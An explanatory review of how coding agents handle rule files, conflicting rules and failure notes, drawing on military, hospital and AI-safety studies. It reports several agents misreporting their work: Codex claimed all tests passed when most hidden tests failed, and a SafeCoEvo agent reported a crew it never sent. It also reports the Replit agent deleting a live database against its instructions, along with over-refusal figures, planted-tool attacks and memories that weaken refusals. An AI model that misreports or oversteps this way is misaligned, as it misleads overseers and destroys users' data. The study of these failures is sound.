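*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports a harmful clash that was found by accident. Four coding agents worked on small web applications for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. The agents worked with no rule file, with a 278-word rule file, and with a neutral file of similar length with no checkable rules. Dhuri wrote tests beforehand from the text of each task and hid them from the agents.

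One rule was that the application had to require an idempotency key for any request that a caller might send twice, such as a payment repeated after a lost connection. The key is a label that the caller attaches to a request so that the application can recognise a repeat and charge the customer only once. Dhuri had adapted this rule from an earlier experiment, though it reads like a lesson from a double charge. It conflicted with another rule, which was to implement exactly what each task specified, because the tasks didn't specify keys on the routes where the trouble arose.

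The table shows the share of hidden tests that each agent's finished work passed. Claude Code attempted all 20 applications, and the others attempted about 12 each.

| Agent | No rule file | Rule file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

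Codex CLI, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, required the key on routes where the task hadn't mentioned one. The hidden tests failed because they sent no key. Codex lost points on six of its 12 applications, while the other three agents mostly built what the task described. Codex passed every test with the neutral file, so the mere presence of a file doesn't explain the drop.

Codex's interpretation was defensible. The rule named payment calls only as an example, and another line told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. Dhuri concedes that the hidden tests reflect one person's reading of the file, so the lost points measure a disagreement about what the file meant, not worse programming. In a live application, though, the same decision would be serious, because the application would suddenly refuse requests that existing customers' software sends without a key.

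The failure was also easy to miss. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rule file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests did pass, presumably because it had written them for the version with the key. Its first report for each of the four applications involved mentioned the compulsory key, so a careful reader could have noticed the addition, but someone who looked only for passing tests would have missed it.

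Each agent attempted each task only once, and the problem carried over from earlier steps to later ones, so the experiment can't show how often Codex would make this choice again. The file served as advice, and one agent interpreted it differently from the other three.

### Whether models mention a conflict

A developer could repair a contradictory file quickly if the agent pointed out the contradiction. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chat models do this, though newer models have since replaced the ones it used. It added contradictory requirements to 100 detailed requests. For example, a request for an email of exactly five sentences would also require at least ten.

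The stronger models were good at finding conflicts when asked to look for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% and DeepSeek-R1 91.5% on a measure that combines the share of conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that were real. When the models were given only the request, they usually didn't mention the conflicts. GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the conflict in 45%, asking for clarification in 36% and stating its own solution in 9%.

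An instruction to look for conflicts and ask about them helped, but it also led to unnecessary questions. GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of requests with one conflict and 40% of requests with none. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rates were 84% and 22%. A line in a rule file such as "Ask whenever two rules conflict" might similarly interrupt a lot of ordinary work, at least with models of that generation.

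When the models did not ask about two conflicting requirements, they were more likely to satisfy the one that came later in the request. If agents treated rule files the same way, a new note at the bottom would tend to override an older one. That would help when the new note is a correction, but do harm when the older one is a safety warning. However, this result comes from short writing requests and may well not apply to rule files. McMillan found no detectable effect of a rule's position within a 250-line rule file, although that test involved no contradiction.

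### Opposed rules in two files

McMillan also tested a contradiction between two files. CLAUDE.md again required the comment at the start of every function, and in half of the 200 sessions AGENTS.md banned all comments inside functions. The agent included the required comment in 63.7% of functions without the contradiction and 64.1% with it. McMillan's statistical analysis favours no effect over an effect by about 19 to 1.

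This is good evidence that the second rule didn't weaken the first, but the conflict was still harmful. Every function with the required comment broke the rule in AGENTS.md, so the agent disregarded that rule about 64% of the time, which would have made it nearly useless to whoever wrote it.

Anthropic warns that Claude may follow either of two conflicting rules, but here the contradiction didn't make the choice any less predictable. This may be because the required comment was specific and had a stated purpose, an internal audit of the code, while the ban was a general style rule. The agent could treat the requirement as an exception to the ban. In Dhuri's file, by contrast, both readings were plausible and nothing settled which one the agent should follow. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and McMillan notes that a contradiction between more similarly worded rules might have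 had more effect.

### Rules against existing code

When a rule and the code disagree, an agent's choice depends a great deal on whether the rule states its priority. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents add a feature to a small web application. The task left one choice open, such as whether to return an ID as a number or as text, and the tests accepted either. Without a rule, agents overwhelmingly copied the existing code. They did so in 359 of 360 runs even when all of that code used the option they would not have chosen by themselves.

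The researchers then asked for the option that none of the existing code used. Some agents received a written rule naming the option and stating that it took precedence over existing code. Others received a short code example, both, or neither. The table shows how many of 15 runs produced working code with the requested option. "Wrapper" means enclosing the whole response in a field called `data`.

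| Guidance | Sonnet 4.6, IDs | Sonnet 4.6, wrapper | GPT-6 Sol, IDs | GPT-6 Sol, wrapper | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Written rule | 15 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 59 |
| Code example | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 38 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 |

GPT-6 Sol always followed the example, but Sonnet often weighed it against the rest of the code. The written rule also worked in all 60 runs of a separate test that placed it in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md instead of in the task. In four open-source projects, a rule in one of those files raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

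A one-sentence rule can outweigh all the old code, which helps a team that wants to change a convention but can hurt a team whose rules are stale. The agent may not be able to tell a new rule that conflicts with old code from an old rule that conflicts with new code unless it checks the project's history. An agent that follows the new rule may well follow the old one too, and so reintroduce the integer customer numbers that the team has abandoned.

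That inference has a weak point, because the rules in the experiment stated their priority and most failure notes don't. An agent might follow the surrounding code instead of a stale note that lacks such a statement. Dhuri planned to test a stale rule but never ran that part of the experiment, so the question is open.

The same results suggest that deleting an outdated rule about coding style is fairly safe, because agents will copy the current style anyway, especially from files close to the new feature. Agents adopted the less usual option in 347 of 360 runs when three files for the same feature used it, but in only 13 when the three files were for a parallel feature. Deleting a warning is riskier, because nothing in a project's code would show the agent that `reset-db` once emptied the live database.

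### Harmless, visible and silent conflicts

A conflict between rules is harmless if the agent can tell which rule takes precedence, or if either choice would do. Writing an exception into a rule is often enough to resolve the conflict. For example, "Never run `reset-db` on live data, but use it freely on disposable databases" does not contradict a rule about clean test databases. If the rules conflict over a preference, such as where to put a component, even an arbitrary choice takes someone only a minute to correct.

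Developers can see a conflict when the agent asks about it, refuses the task, or fails a check it didn't write. This slows the work, but it gives the developer a reason to repair the rule file. Dhuri's hidden tests exposed the compulsory key because they were based on the task, not on the agent's interpretation of the rule file.

The dangerous conflicts produce no visible error. The agent chooses one rule, builds and tests its work to follow that rule, and reports success. The developer has no reason to look at the file, so the contradiction remains for the next session.

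When two rules conflict and an agent silently picks one, the danger is greatest if the rule it drops is a safety warning, because breaking such a rule usually has no immediate consequence. James Reason makes this point about the operators at Chernobyl and the crew of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Both groups had probably broken rules before without suffering for it. An agent that follows "Always start from a clean test database" and ignores the ban on `reset-db` might empty disposable databases for months, then empty the live one in a session where the settings point to it.

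## From written lesson to changed practice: military, corporate and hospital evidence

After adding "Never run `reset-db`" to the rule file, the developer may consider the accident dealt with. Armed forces have different names for a lesson that is written down and one that has changed what people do. They have a long history of writing lessons down and then repeating the mistakes.

### Lessons identified and lessons learned

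NATO calls a problem a "lesson identified" once staff have documented it and traced it to a cause, and a commander or other senior leader has recognised a remedy. It becomes a "lesson learned" only after somebody has carried out the remedy and, where necessary, checked that it worked. As NATO (2022) writes in its *Lessons Learned Handbook*, "A lesson is not learned until something changes in the way we operate." The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's current process also has an evaluation phase after the resolution phase.

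NATO's handbook uses "validation" to mean checking that the completed remedy has corrected the original problem. It advises a more thorough check when the remedy affects something mission-critical, and suggests asking an expert who did not help carry it out. It also warns that acting on unexamined observations might be "at best wasteful and at worst dangerous". AI agents with memory often skip this examination, because they can save an observation in one session and act on it in the next.

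By NATO's standard, a new line in a rule file is at most a "lesson identified", because the agent will read it next time but nobody has checked whether it prevents the failure. If an agent makes a mistake in one session out of 20, the developer needs 59 sessions in a row without the mistake before the chance of such a run, even if the note had no effect, drops below 5%. For a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 sessions, the developer needs almost 3,000. The developer can do better by recreating the dangerous situation with a copy of the live database and running the agent there with and without the note.

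### What auditors found in the armed forces

By the early 1990s, the US Army had a well-developed system for identifying lessons. Observers and electronic instruments recorded mock battles at its training centres, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned analysed the results and sent its findings to the 18 schools responsible for the Army's training and doctrine. GAO's *Army Training* (1993) found that units still repeated many of the same mistakes, such as poorly coordinated reconnaissance.

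Friendly fire is the most instructive case. In August 1988, a tank on a firing range in Germany accidentally hit two infantry vehicles, causing several casualties. The Center then studied exercises at the National Training Center in California, where units fire lasers instead of shells, and found that units were "destroying" their own side's tanks. In February 1989 the Army issued a plan covering six areas, including land navigation and target identification, and assigned responsibility for each action. The responsible organisations either did not carry out the actions or kept no record of what they did, and the problems continued in 1990.

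The Army issued another plan in December 1990, as it prepared for the Gulf War. This plan added only two areas to the earlier six, but the Army implemented it more aggressively, and friendly-fire problems declined. The comparison suggests that follow-through mattered more than a better diagnosis, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The approaching war would have made commanders take friendly fire more seriously with or without a plan.

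According to GAO, the Army's system did not rank lessons by importance or track what the schools did with them. Senior officers approved a list of 28 priority problems in April 1988, but the Army never carried out the plan to resolve them. By the time of the audit, everyone involved had left the command and there were no records of what had happened. Officials at the Engineer School needed several days to find a copy of another 1988 plan, on battlefield supplies and fortifications. Similar deficiencies were still appearing four years after that plan.

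Army officials reasonably argued that the mistakes had become less severe, that some tasks were very difficult, and that an army constantly training new soldiers should expect beginners' mistakes. GAO conceded that they might be right about severity. The point about beginners applies even more to agents, which start every session as beginners. A repeated mistake therefore doesn't prove that a note is useless. The developer has to know whether the mistake has become less frequent.

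The Army set up a programme in April 1994 to rank problems and assign responsibility for fixing them, and GAO closed both of its recommendations as implemented. This shows that the Army had adopted the procedures, but not that units had stopped repeating mistakes.

GAO's *Military Training* (1995) extended the inquiry to all the services and the Joint Staff, and found that lessons were lost at every stage. Marine Corps officials had received only about half of the reports that units had to submit after exercises. One Air Force command held more than 4,000 lessons, but its units asked for information from the database only about once a week. Among the services, only the Army routinely analysed its lessons for trends. An Air Force report on the operation in Somalia found that almost every problem there had been documented in earlier exercises and operations.

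The Navy did not enter a lesson in its database if a similar one was already there. This kept the database tidy but hid how often a problem returned. A developer who merges duplicate failure notes can lose the same information, but can avoid this by keeping one rule and recording the date of each repeat, preferably in a comment that the agent doesn't have to read.

The services were also weak at checking remedies. The Navy had no requirement to validate them, and other services had not fully carried out their own requirements. In the one success GAO found, the Army analysed friendly-fire incidents at its main training centre from 1990 to 1993 and drew up a plan to correct them, after which such incidents fell by more than half. GAO does not separate the plan's effect from that of other training changes in that period.

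NATO had similar trouble two decades later. NATO's *IBAN Performance Audit Report* (2017) examined five major exercises held in 2013 and 2014. Of the 142 lessons identified, NATO had formally recognised only three as learned. The true number was probably higher, because commands reported other lessons as addressed or closed without completing the formal process. Record-keeping was poor even for those three, two of which were still labelled "lesson identified" in NATO's shared database.

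According to NATO's auditors, the number was low partly because nobody had overall charge of the process for each exercise. By the end of September 2015, commanders had delivered none of the required reports on remedies for the four 2014 exercises, and the reports were between 189 and 399 days late. Some commands wanted to test a remedy in another exercise before calling the lesson learned, which could take a year or more. By then, the staff who understood the problem might have left.

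GAO's *Military Training* (2010), based on visits to training sites and interviews with trainers and deploying units, found that trainers had made significant changes in response to lessons from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In May 2009, for example, enemy fighters escaped dressed as women because male Marines were not allowed to engage with Afghan women. By July, the Marine Corps was training teams of female Marines for that work. After two units reported that their leaders had too little preparation for supply patrols, one logistics group created a five-day course on them.

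These changes did not spread evenly. One site had soldiers practise escaping from an overturned vehicle in a simulator, by day and night, on land and in water, while another gave a short demonstration. At one site, trainers taught reservists one way to clear a building before mobilisation, and other trainers taught mobilised soldiers a different way. GAO did not measure whether the new training reduced casualties, but the cases show that lessons can change practice within months when the person who receives them has the authority to act.

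Later reviews of the shared US database found familiar problems. GAO's *Operational Contract Support* (2015) found that commands varied in how much they used the database, the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, for lessons about hiring contractors to support operations. This was partly because the system had no label for the subject and no agreed place to put such lessons. The Joint Staff later added both. In 2018 GAO found that the Air Force and Navy were recording lessons from F-35 fighter deployments, but that the F-35 programme was not sharing them with all the services.

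### Project reviews and software outages

Companies have similar difficulty with end-of-project reviews. Williams (2006), in *How do organisations learn from projects?*, surveyed project managers and received 522 usable responses. Of the respondents, 62.4% said their organisations had formal procedures for learning lessons, but only 11.7% of that group, or about 7% of all respondents, said people followed them closely.

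| Where lessons went, according to respondents | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| From the individual to the project team | 47.8% |
| To other project teams | 35.6% |
| Elsewhere in the organisation | 22.2% |

Other answers in the survey were more favourable. Organisations incorporated lessons into their processes at least sometimes in 65.5% of cases, and 56.9% of organisations had changed their strategy because of them. Respondents were also much more likely to say they had become better project managers than to say their projects had become more successful. People may therefore learn from reviews without passing much on, a private benefit that has no equivalent for an agent.

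The respondents were probably more interested in lessons than most managers, since they had chosen to open a link about learning from projects. The survey also measured opinions rather than results. Williams (2008), in *How do organizations learn lessons from projects*, attributes part of the difficulty to project organisations being temporary, since the team that learned something breaks up when the project ends.

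After an outage, engineers at software companies write a postmortem, an account of what went wrong that usually includes a list of actions to prevent a repeat. Google (2017) argues that a team that leaves those actions unfinished is implicitly accepting the same outage again, but admits that its own teams are far from perfect at completing them.

Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a case in which engineers did follow up. After an outage that forced them to reinstall machines in several racks, they spent weeks auditing their automation and adding checks to it. They also changed the process for taking machines out of service so that repeating it by mistake would do no further damage. A similar incident three years later was much smaller and developed more slowly, which Google credits to those changes. This is one example that the company chose to publish, so it can't show how often follow-up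 succeeds. But because the engineers had changed the software, the protection didn't depend on anyone remembering the first outage.

### The hospital ranking of remedies

Hospitals also investigate serious accidents and draw up remedies. RCA2 ("root cause analyses and actions"), guidance for US hospitals that the National Patient Safety Foundation published in 2015, ranks those remedies by how much they rely on people to be careful. Suppose a nurse injects a concentrated drug that should have been diluted first. The hospital could send a reminder to every nurse, require a checklist, or stop keeping the concentrate on the ward. Removing the concentrate relies least on nurses being careful, because it prevents the error even when a nurse is tired and overlooks the reminder.

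The last column of the table applies the same idea to the invented database accident.

| Strength | How the remedy works | Hospital examples | Remedies for the `reset-db` accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | People have to remember it and take care | A new policy, a warning, ordinary training | A line in the rule file |
| Intermediate | It supports memory or reduces the chance of error | A checklist, fewer distractions | A checklist the agent must complete before deleting data |
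| Stronger | It removes the hazard or blocks the error | Redesigned equipment, connectors that fit only the right tube | No credentials for the live database on development machines |

By this standard, nearly every failure note is a weak remedy because, like a new policy, it works only if the agent reads it, recognises the situation and complies.

The ranking comes from safety engineering, where removing a hazard has long been preferred to warning people about it. It is based on reasoning about how remedies work, so a hospital can't use it to predict how many injuries a particular remedy will prevent. A weak remedy can still be the best one available if redesign is impossible. The Army seems to have reduced friendly fire largely by changing its training, which RCA2 ranks below redesign, once somebody made sure the changes happened. Staff could also learn to bypass an automatic check that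 a hospital installs. So the ranking is a good guide to which remedy to try first, but it doesn't replace NATO's step of checking whether the remedy worked.

### Failures that return despite the notes

*DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's failures resembled later ones while it was collecting lessons. The work is part of a project to build an AI tutor for Vietnamese students, but this test used 500 financial calculations. The agent failed 142 of them, judged against the known answers. For each failure, a language model turned the combined description of the error and diagnosis of its cause into a list of numbers representing the text's meaning. Two failures were counted as related if the similarity of their lists was above 0.8, where identical texts score 1.

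Of the 142 failures, 115 (81.0%) resembled at least one later failure, 73 (51.4%) resembled at least five, and 17 (12.0%) resembled at least twenty. Adding a lesson after each failure evidently did not eliminate that kind of mistake.

The 81% figure sounds worse than it is because it counts every failure that has a later match. If an agent makes the same mistake five times, the first four all count. The other 27 failures had no later match, and 27 kinds of mistake, each occurring about five times, would produce the reported percentage. Two descriptions can also be similar because both concern financial formulas, even if the errors had different causes. Most importantly, there was no comparison with an agent that collected no lessons, so the lessons may have prevented many other repeats. The result is good evidence that writing notes doesn't end a type of failure, but it doesn't show how much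 the notes helped.

The same study provides clearer evidence of the risk of only adding lessons. On a financial data labelling task, an agent's list grew to 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens over 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on separate validation tasks peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and then fell to 6.85%. By the end, 71.8% of its responses contained no final answer that the researchers' program could extract. The agent had largely lost the ability to follow the task's basic instructions. Reviewing the lessons one by one would not have revealed this.

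Nguyen and colleagues then tried a system that can revise, merge and delete lessons on the list as well as add them. It also stores past failures that a check against the right answer has confirmed, along with the changes to the list that followed each one. When the agent fails again, the model that diagnoses the failure has access to up to five related cases and the changes made after them. This is a simple form of NATO's validation, because a recurrence becomes evidence that the earlier remedy didn't work.

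When the agent could only add lessons, it got 70.0% of new financial calculations and 53.6% of the labels right. With both changes, it got 80.5% and 59.7%. The stored failures also helped on their own. The exact differences are uncertain because the experiment ran each version only once, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The gain on the calculations was 21 more correct answers out of 200. Allowing every kind of edit helped less than allowing only merging.

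### When a note should become enforcement

An accident in July 2025 closely resembled the invented one. The technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which offers online programming tools. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze, although its written instructions prohibited changes without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

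The Replit accident shows that a clear prohibition can fail in the situation it was written for. It can't show how often agents break written rules, because nobody reports the sessions in which an agent obeyed. Replit's response was a strong remedy in the hospital sense, because an agent working on a separate database can't damage the live one, however it interprets its instructions.

Enforcement has costs too, because it can block useful work and somebody has to maintain it. A simple comparison helps to decide when it is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance per session that the agent attempts the harmful action despite the note, *d* the share of attempts that the check would stop, and *L* the loss from one accident. On the other side, *f* is the chance per session that the check blocks legitimate work, *c* is the cost of each such interruption, and *m* is the cost of upkeep per session. Enforcement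 pays for itself if

p × d × L > f × c + m.

Suppose the agent would run `reset-db` on live data once in 2,000 sessions, each accident would cost $50,000, and a check would stop 90% of those attempts. The check would save an average of $22.50 per session. If it costs 20 cents per session to maintain and blocks legitimate work once in 50 sessions, at $5 each time, its total cost is 30 cents per session. These figures are invented, but the check would still be worth having even if the accident were 50 times rarer.

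A rule can be worth enforcing with a program even when breaking it does little harm. If an agent makes the same formatting mistake every day and a program can correct it without false alarms, there is no reason to keep telling the agent about it. Another good reason to enforce a rule is that the agent repeated the mistake with the note in its context. That is evidence that the note is too weak, and repeating it in capital letters would still rely on the agent to comply. The evidence is much weaker if the agent had to open the note itself and never did, because the problem may be how the note was delivered.

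An enforced check is also easier to test than a note. The developer can run the forbidden command on a copy of the system and see whether the check stops it. One attempt is fairly strong evidence, because an ordinary program given the same input will do the same thing again. An agent may follow a note nine times and ignore it the tenth, so a note needs repeated testing.

However, a check can only stop what it is designed to detect. A filter that matches the name `reset-db` won't stop an agent that empties the tables with its own commands. Protection works better the closer it is to the harm. Removing the agent's credentials for the live database blocks every route that depends on them, including ones nobody has thought of. If the agent can restore the credentials or switch off the check, the protection again depends on its cooperation.

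Many failure notes call for judgement that a program can't supply. A program could make the agent in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger open the log before quoting a decision, but it couldn't ensure that the agent understood which decision still applied. Advice to find the cause of a bug before changing the code, or to tell the user when a requirement is unclear, also requires judgement. For such rules, the practical options are a note, a review by a person or another model, or a combination of these.

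An automatic check also enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one. If a test had enforced Codex's reading of the payment-key rule in Dhuri's experiment, the other three agents would have had to make the key compulsory too. The developer should settle a rule's scope before automating it, and let a person approve exceptions. If exceptions are frequent, people may start approving them without looking, which would make the check little better than a reminder.

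Even with a reliable check in place, a note can save time. An agent that only gets a refusal may try several other ways to clear the data, whereas one that also reads "use the disposable database for tests" can switch to that database. Once the agent has no access to the live database, the developer can safely replace "Never run `reset-db`" with that instruction.

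## Whether notes make agents act more safely

Notes can help an agent complete more tasks without making it any less dangerous. Most of the experiments described so far counted the tasks agents solved or the rules they obeyed, which doesn't measure how often they do harm. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured harm directly. Some found that notes about past mistakes reduced it, and others found that memories of ordinary work increased it.

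### What to count

The most direct measure of safety is the number of harmful actions an agent takes, such as deleting live data or sending one patient's details to another. Researchers also count how often the agent refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal).

How often an agent refuses harmful requests is a poor measure of its accident risk, because accidents can happen when nobody has asked for anything harmful. The developer in the `reset-db` case only wanted a failing test fixed. Counting harmful actions does cover accidents, but an agent can score well on that measure by failing at most tasks. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a browser agent that caused an incident in only 47 of 210 risky tasks but also completed only 8 of 35 safe ones, so much of its apparent safety was probably due to incompetence.

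Because most requests are harmless, even a small increase in the over-refusal rate can block many legitimate ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a new note raises the refusal rate from 80% to 90% for harmful requests and from 1% to 3% for harmless ones. The agent then refuses 10 more harmful requests and 198 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the harm is a deleted database, but not if it is a mildly rude email. Dai and Wang's rules similarly led agents to refuse or abandon legitimate work.

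### Blocking plans that resemble an incident

AIR is a system that turns each incident into a rule for blocking similar plans. A developer first writes incident rules, each with a tool that triggers it, a description of the harm to look for, and a remedy. One such rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. The agent checks whether it has just copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, makes sure no others remain, and ends the task.

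The agent then writes a second rule based on what happened. In this case, the rule blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into a user's folders. In later tasks, the system makes the agent check each new plan against these blocking rules before it acts. This combines a note with enforcement, because a program guarantees that the check happens but a language model decides whether the rule applies.

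Xiao and colleagues ran the same risky tasks three times with GPT-5, carrying the blocking rules over from one round to the next.

| Tasks | Incidents, round 1 (no blocking rules yet) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Blocking rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 coding tasks | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| 100 household tasks | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| 50 browser tasks | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The drop in coding and household incidents is too large to be luck, but it shows only that the rules prevent repeats. Nine rules were enough for 54 coding incidents, which is encouraging because each must cover several. However, nobody has tested those rules on held-out tasks. The researchers also based the incident rules on the test sets' descriptions of their risks, so the system was given in advance the kinds of harm to look for. An unforeseen kind of accident might not trigger any rule.

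The researchers tested for false alarms on 50 safe household tasks that resembled dangerous ones, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork. The system did not flag any of these, or any of the 35 safe browser tasks, as an incident. With no false alarms in 50 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The result covers only the incident rules, which detect harm that has already happened. Blocking rules assess a plan in advance, so they are more likely to stop legitimate work, but the researchers give no false-alarm rate for them. The checks made safe tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

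GPT-5 could also write the incident rules, after seeing three examples written by developers and some of the risky tasks. Its rules detected 84.6% of coding incidents and 96.0% of household incidents, while the developers' rules detected 95.6% and 100%. Some of GPT-5's rules were too narrow or too broad. A rule about putting a metal fork in the microwave missed other dangerous objects, and a rule that a microwave may cause a fire was so abstract that it could cause false alarms. Other rules prescribed impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file.

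The same study offers some evidence that a rule should include the right response. When the researchers removed the remedies and left the agent to work out its own, the rate of successful clean-ups fell from 92.3% to 81.0% in the household setting and from 97.7% to 76.6% in the browser setting.

### General policies and local exceptions

AIR writes a blocking rule after a single incident, whereas *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) requires more evidence for a general rule. LiSA improves a guardrail, a model that allows or refuses proposed actions. Users report the guardrail's wrong decisions, and at the end of each day a stronger model turns the reports into at most three general policies. For example, one policy lets people in confidential jobs share public information. Because users also report wrong refusals, a failure note can be a permission. A developer who writes notes only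 after harmful actions will never get corrections for wrong refusals.

Each policy has a count of supporting reports, *s*, and contradicting ones. LiSA treats the policy's reliability as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. It then calculates a cautious estimate, which the true reliability exceeds with 95% probability. For a policy with no contradictions, this is

confidence = 0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

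The guardrail receives a policy only if the policy's confidence is at least 0.55. One supporting report gives a confidence of 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61, so a policy with no contradictions needs five supporting reports. With one contradiction, it needs about seven.

A general policy can still be wrong in particular cases. When similar reports have different right answers, LiSA writes local rules that state what distinguishes them. For instance, it may be fine to mention that a friend attended a public lecture, but not that he attended a meeting of a radical fringe group. Local rules don't have to pass the confidence threshold. They direct the guardrail to a detail, and LiSA also tells it how many reports support and contradict them.

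The researchers simulated five or ten days of use on three sets of privacy and safety decisions, then tested the guardrail on held-out cases. They scored it by macro-F1, which averages performance on cases it should allow and cases it should refuse. A perfect score is 1, and a guardrail that refuses everything scores 0.33 if half the cases should be refused.

| Guardrail | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
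|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General policies only, in the style of ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |
| LiSA without the confidence threshold | 0.959 | 0.854 |

The threshold made little difference when every report was correct, but it preserved most of the improvement when a fifth of them were wrong. With correct reports, the score fell to 0.931 without local rules and to 0.915 when a weaker model wrote the policies.

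The evidence count is crude because a new policy gets credit for every report from that day with the same right answer, whatever the report was about. So five unrelated wrong refusals on a day with no wrong permissions are enough to put a new permission into use. Kim and colleagues don't report over-refusal separately, so it is unclear whether the guardrail improved mainly by stopping more harm or by blocking less legitimate work. They also tested single decisions rather than an agent at work.

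Like Anthropic's advice to wait for a second failure, the five-report rule works for frequent, minor mistakes but not for `reset-db`, because the team would have to lose its data five times before the rule took effect.

### Notes updated after every task

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the most ambitious of these systems on an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. After each task, a model processes the full record and the benchmark's evaluation, then either revises a set of safety files or leaves them unchanged. These files contain general instructions, lessons from experience, procedures, limits on what the agent may do without permission, and directions for using a separate guard model. The system also periodically retrains the guard model, so it does more than write notes.

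One lesson came from a task about power cuts in the northern part of a city. The agent could see three grids, labelled Sectors 1 to 3, and remarked that it wasn't clear which one was northern. It sent a repair crew to Sector 1 anyway and tried to restore the power there. A final check showed no crew on its way, but the agent reported that it had sent one. According to the resulting notes, acknowledging an ambiguity doesn't resolve it, and the agent should investigate further, ask the user or offer a plan without making changes. The notes add that it should report what its checks show.

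Over a sequence of 1,024 tasks, the full system had unsafe outcomes in 14.0% of tasks and completed 76.1%. The best competing system, which also learned from experience, had unsafe outcomes in 24.1% and completed 63.9%. Results on the 300 held-out tasks were more mixed. Of these tasks, 200 included a planted tool meant to divert the agent from its assignment, and the other 100 involved risks but no planted attack.

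| Safety system | No attack: unsafe | No attack: completed | Attack: unsafe | Attack: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 89.5% | 2% |
| Original safety files | 17% | 73% | 20% | 2% |
| Files revised during 512 tasks | 23% | 67% | 0% | 86.5% |
| Revised files, guard retrained on 1,024 tasks | 17% | 72% | 0% | 85% |

On the attack tasks, the revised files eliminated unsafe outcomes and greatly reduced the agent's excessive caution. With the original files, the agent did no harm but failed to complete the assignment in 78% of these runs, presumably because the agent or its guard stopped work when it encountered the attack. With the revised files, the agent usually ignored the attack and finished the job.

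On the tasks without an attack, agents using the revised files had six more unsafe outcomes per hundred tasks and completed six fewer. These differences could be chance, but there is no sign that the lessons helped. The likely reason is that planted attacks resemble each other even in new settings, whereas the other risks vary much more. The revised files brought only small gains on two further benchmarks. On one, where the original files had already prevented every unsafe outcome, completed tasks rose from 20.8% to 26.4%. On the other, correct responses rose from 45.3% to 46.7%.

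### Memories of harmless work

Agents also store notes about tasks that didn't involve safety, and some of these notes make later harm more likely. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B solve ordinary programming tasks and save the strategies it had used. They then asked it to write harmful software, with and without those strategies in its context. Adding the strategies lowered the agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests for which it produced harmful software from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25% of requests, so refusals and harmful actions need to be counted separately.

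The model's parameters and settings were the same in both conditions, so the added text must have caused the change. This comparison can't show whether the strategies were responsible or whether any long text about programming would have had the same effect.

The same researchers also wrote 40 invented histories in which a shortcut, such as giving customers refunds, had earned good ratings. Seven models then handled a new case in which the shortcut was inappropriate. They took it in 71.8% of cases on average with the histories in context, and never without them. Telling the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide for itself reduced this to 51.4%. In the programming test, the same advice reduced the rate of harmful software from 20.6% to 13.1%. The advice is easy to add, but most of the unsafe behavior remained.

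Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (a different paper from the one on repaired failures), tested whether the content of memories matters or only their length. Their agents collected memories from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, then received harmful instructions. As a control, the researchers replaced the memories with a more detailed version of the agent's standing instructions that matched the memories' average length. The table shows the percentage of harmful instructions that succeeded.

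| Model | Browser: no memory | Browser: memories | Browser: longer instructions | Household: no memory | Household: memories | Household: longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
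| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Memories increased harm in every row, while longer instructions had little effect. The longer instructions aren't a perfectly neutral control, because a model wrote the extra text and could add clarifications and constraints. Some of these may have made the agent more cautious and hidden a small effect of length. Still, the content of the memories is the most plausible cause of the increase.

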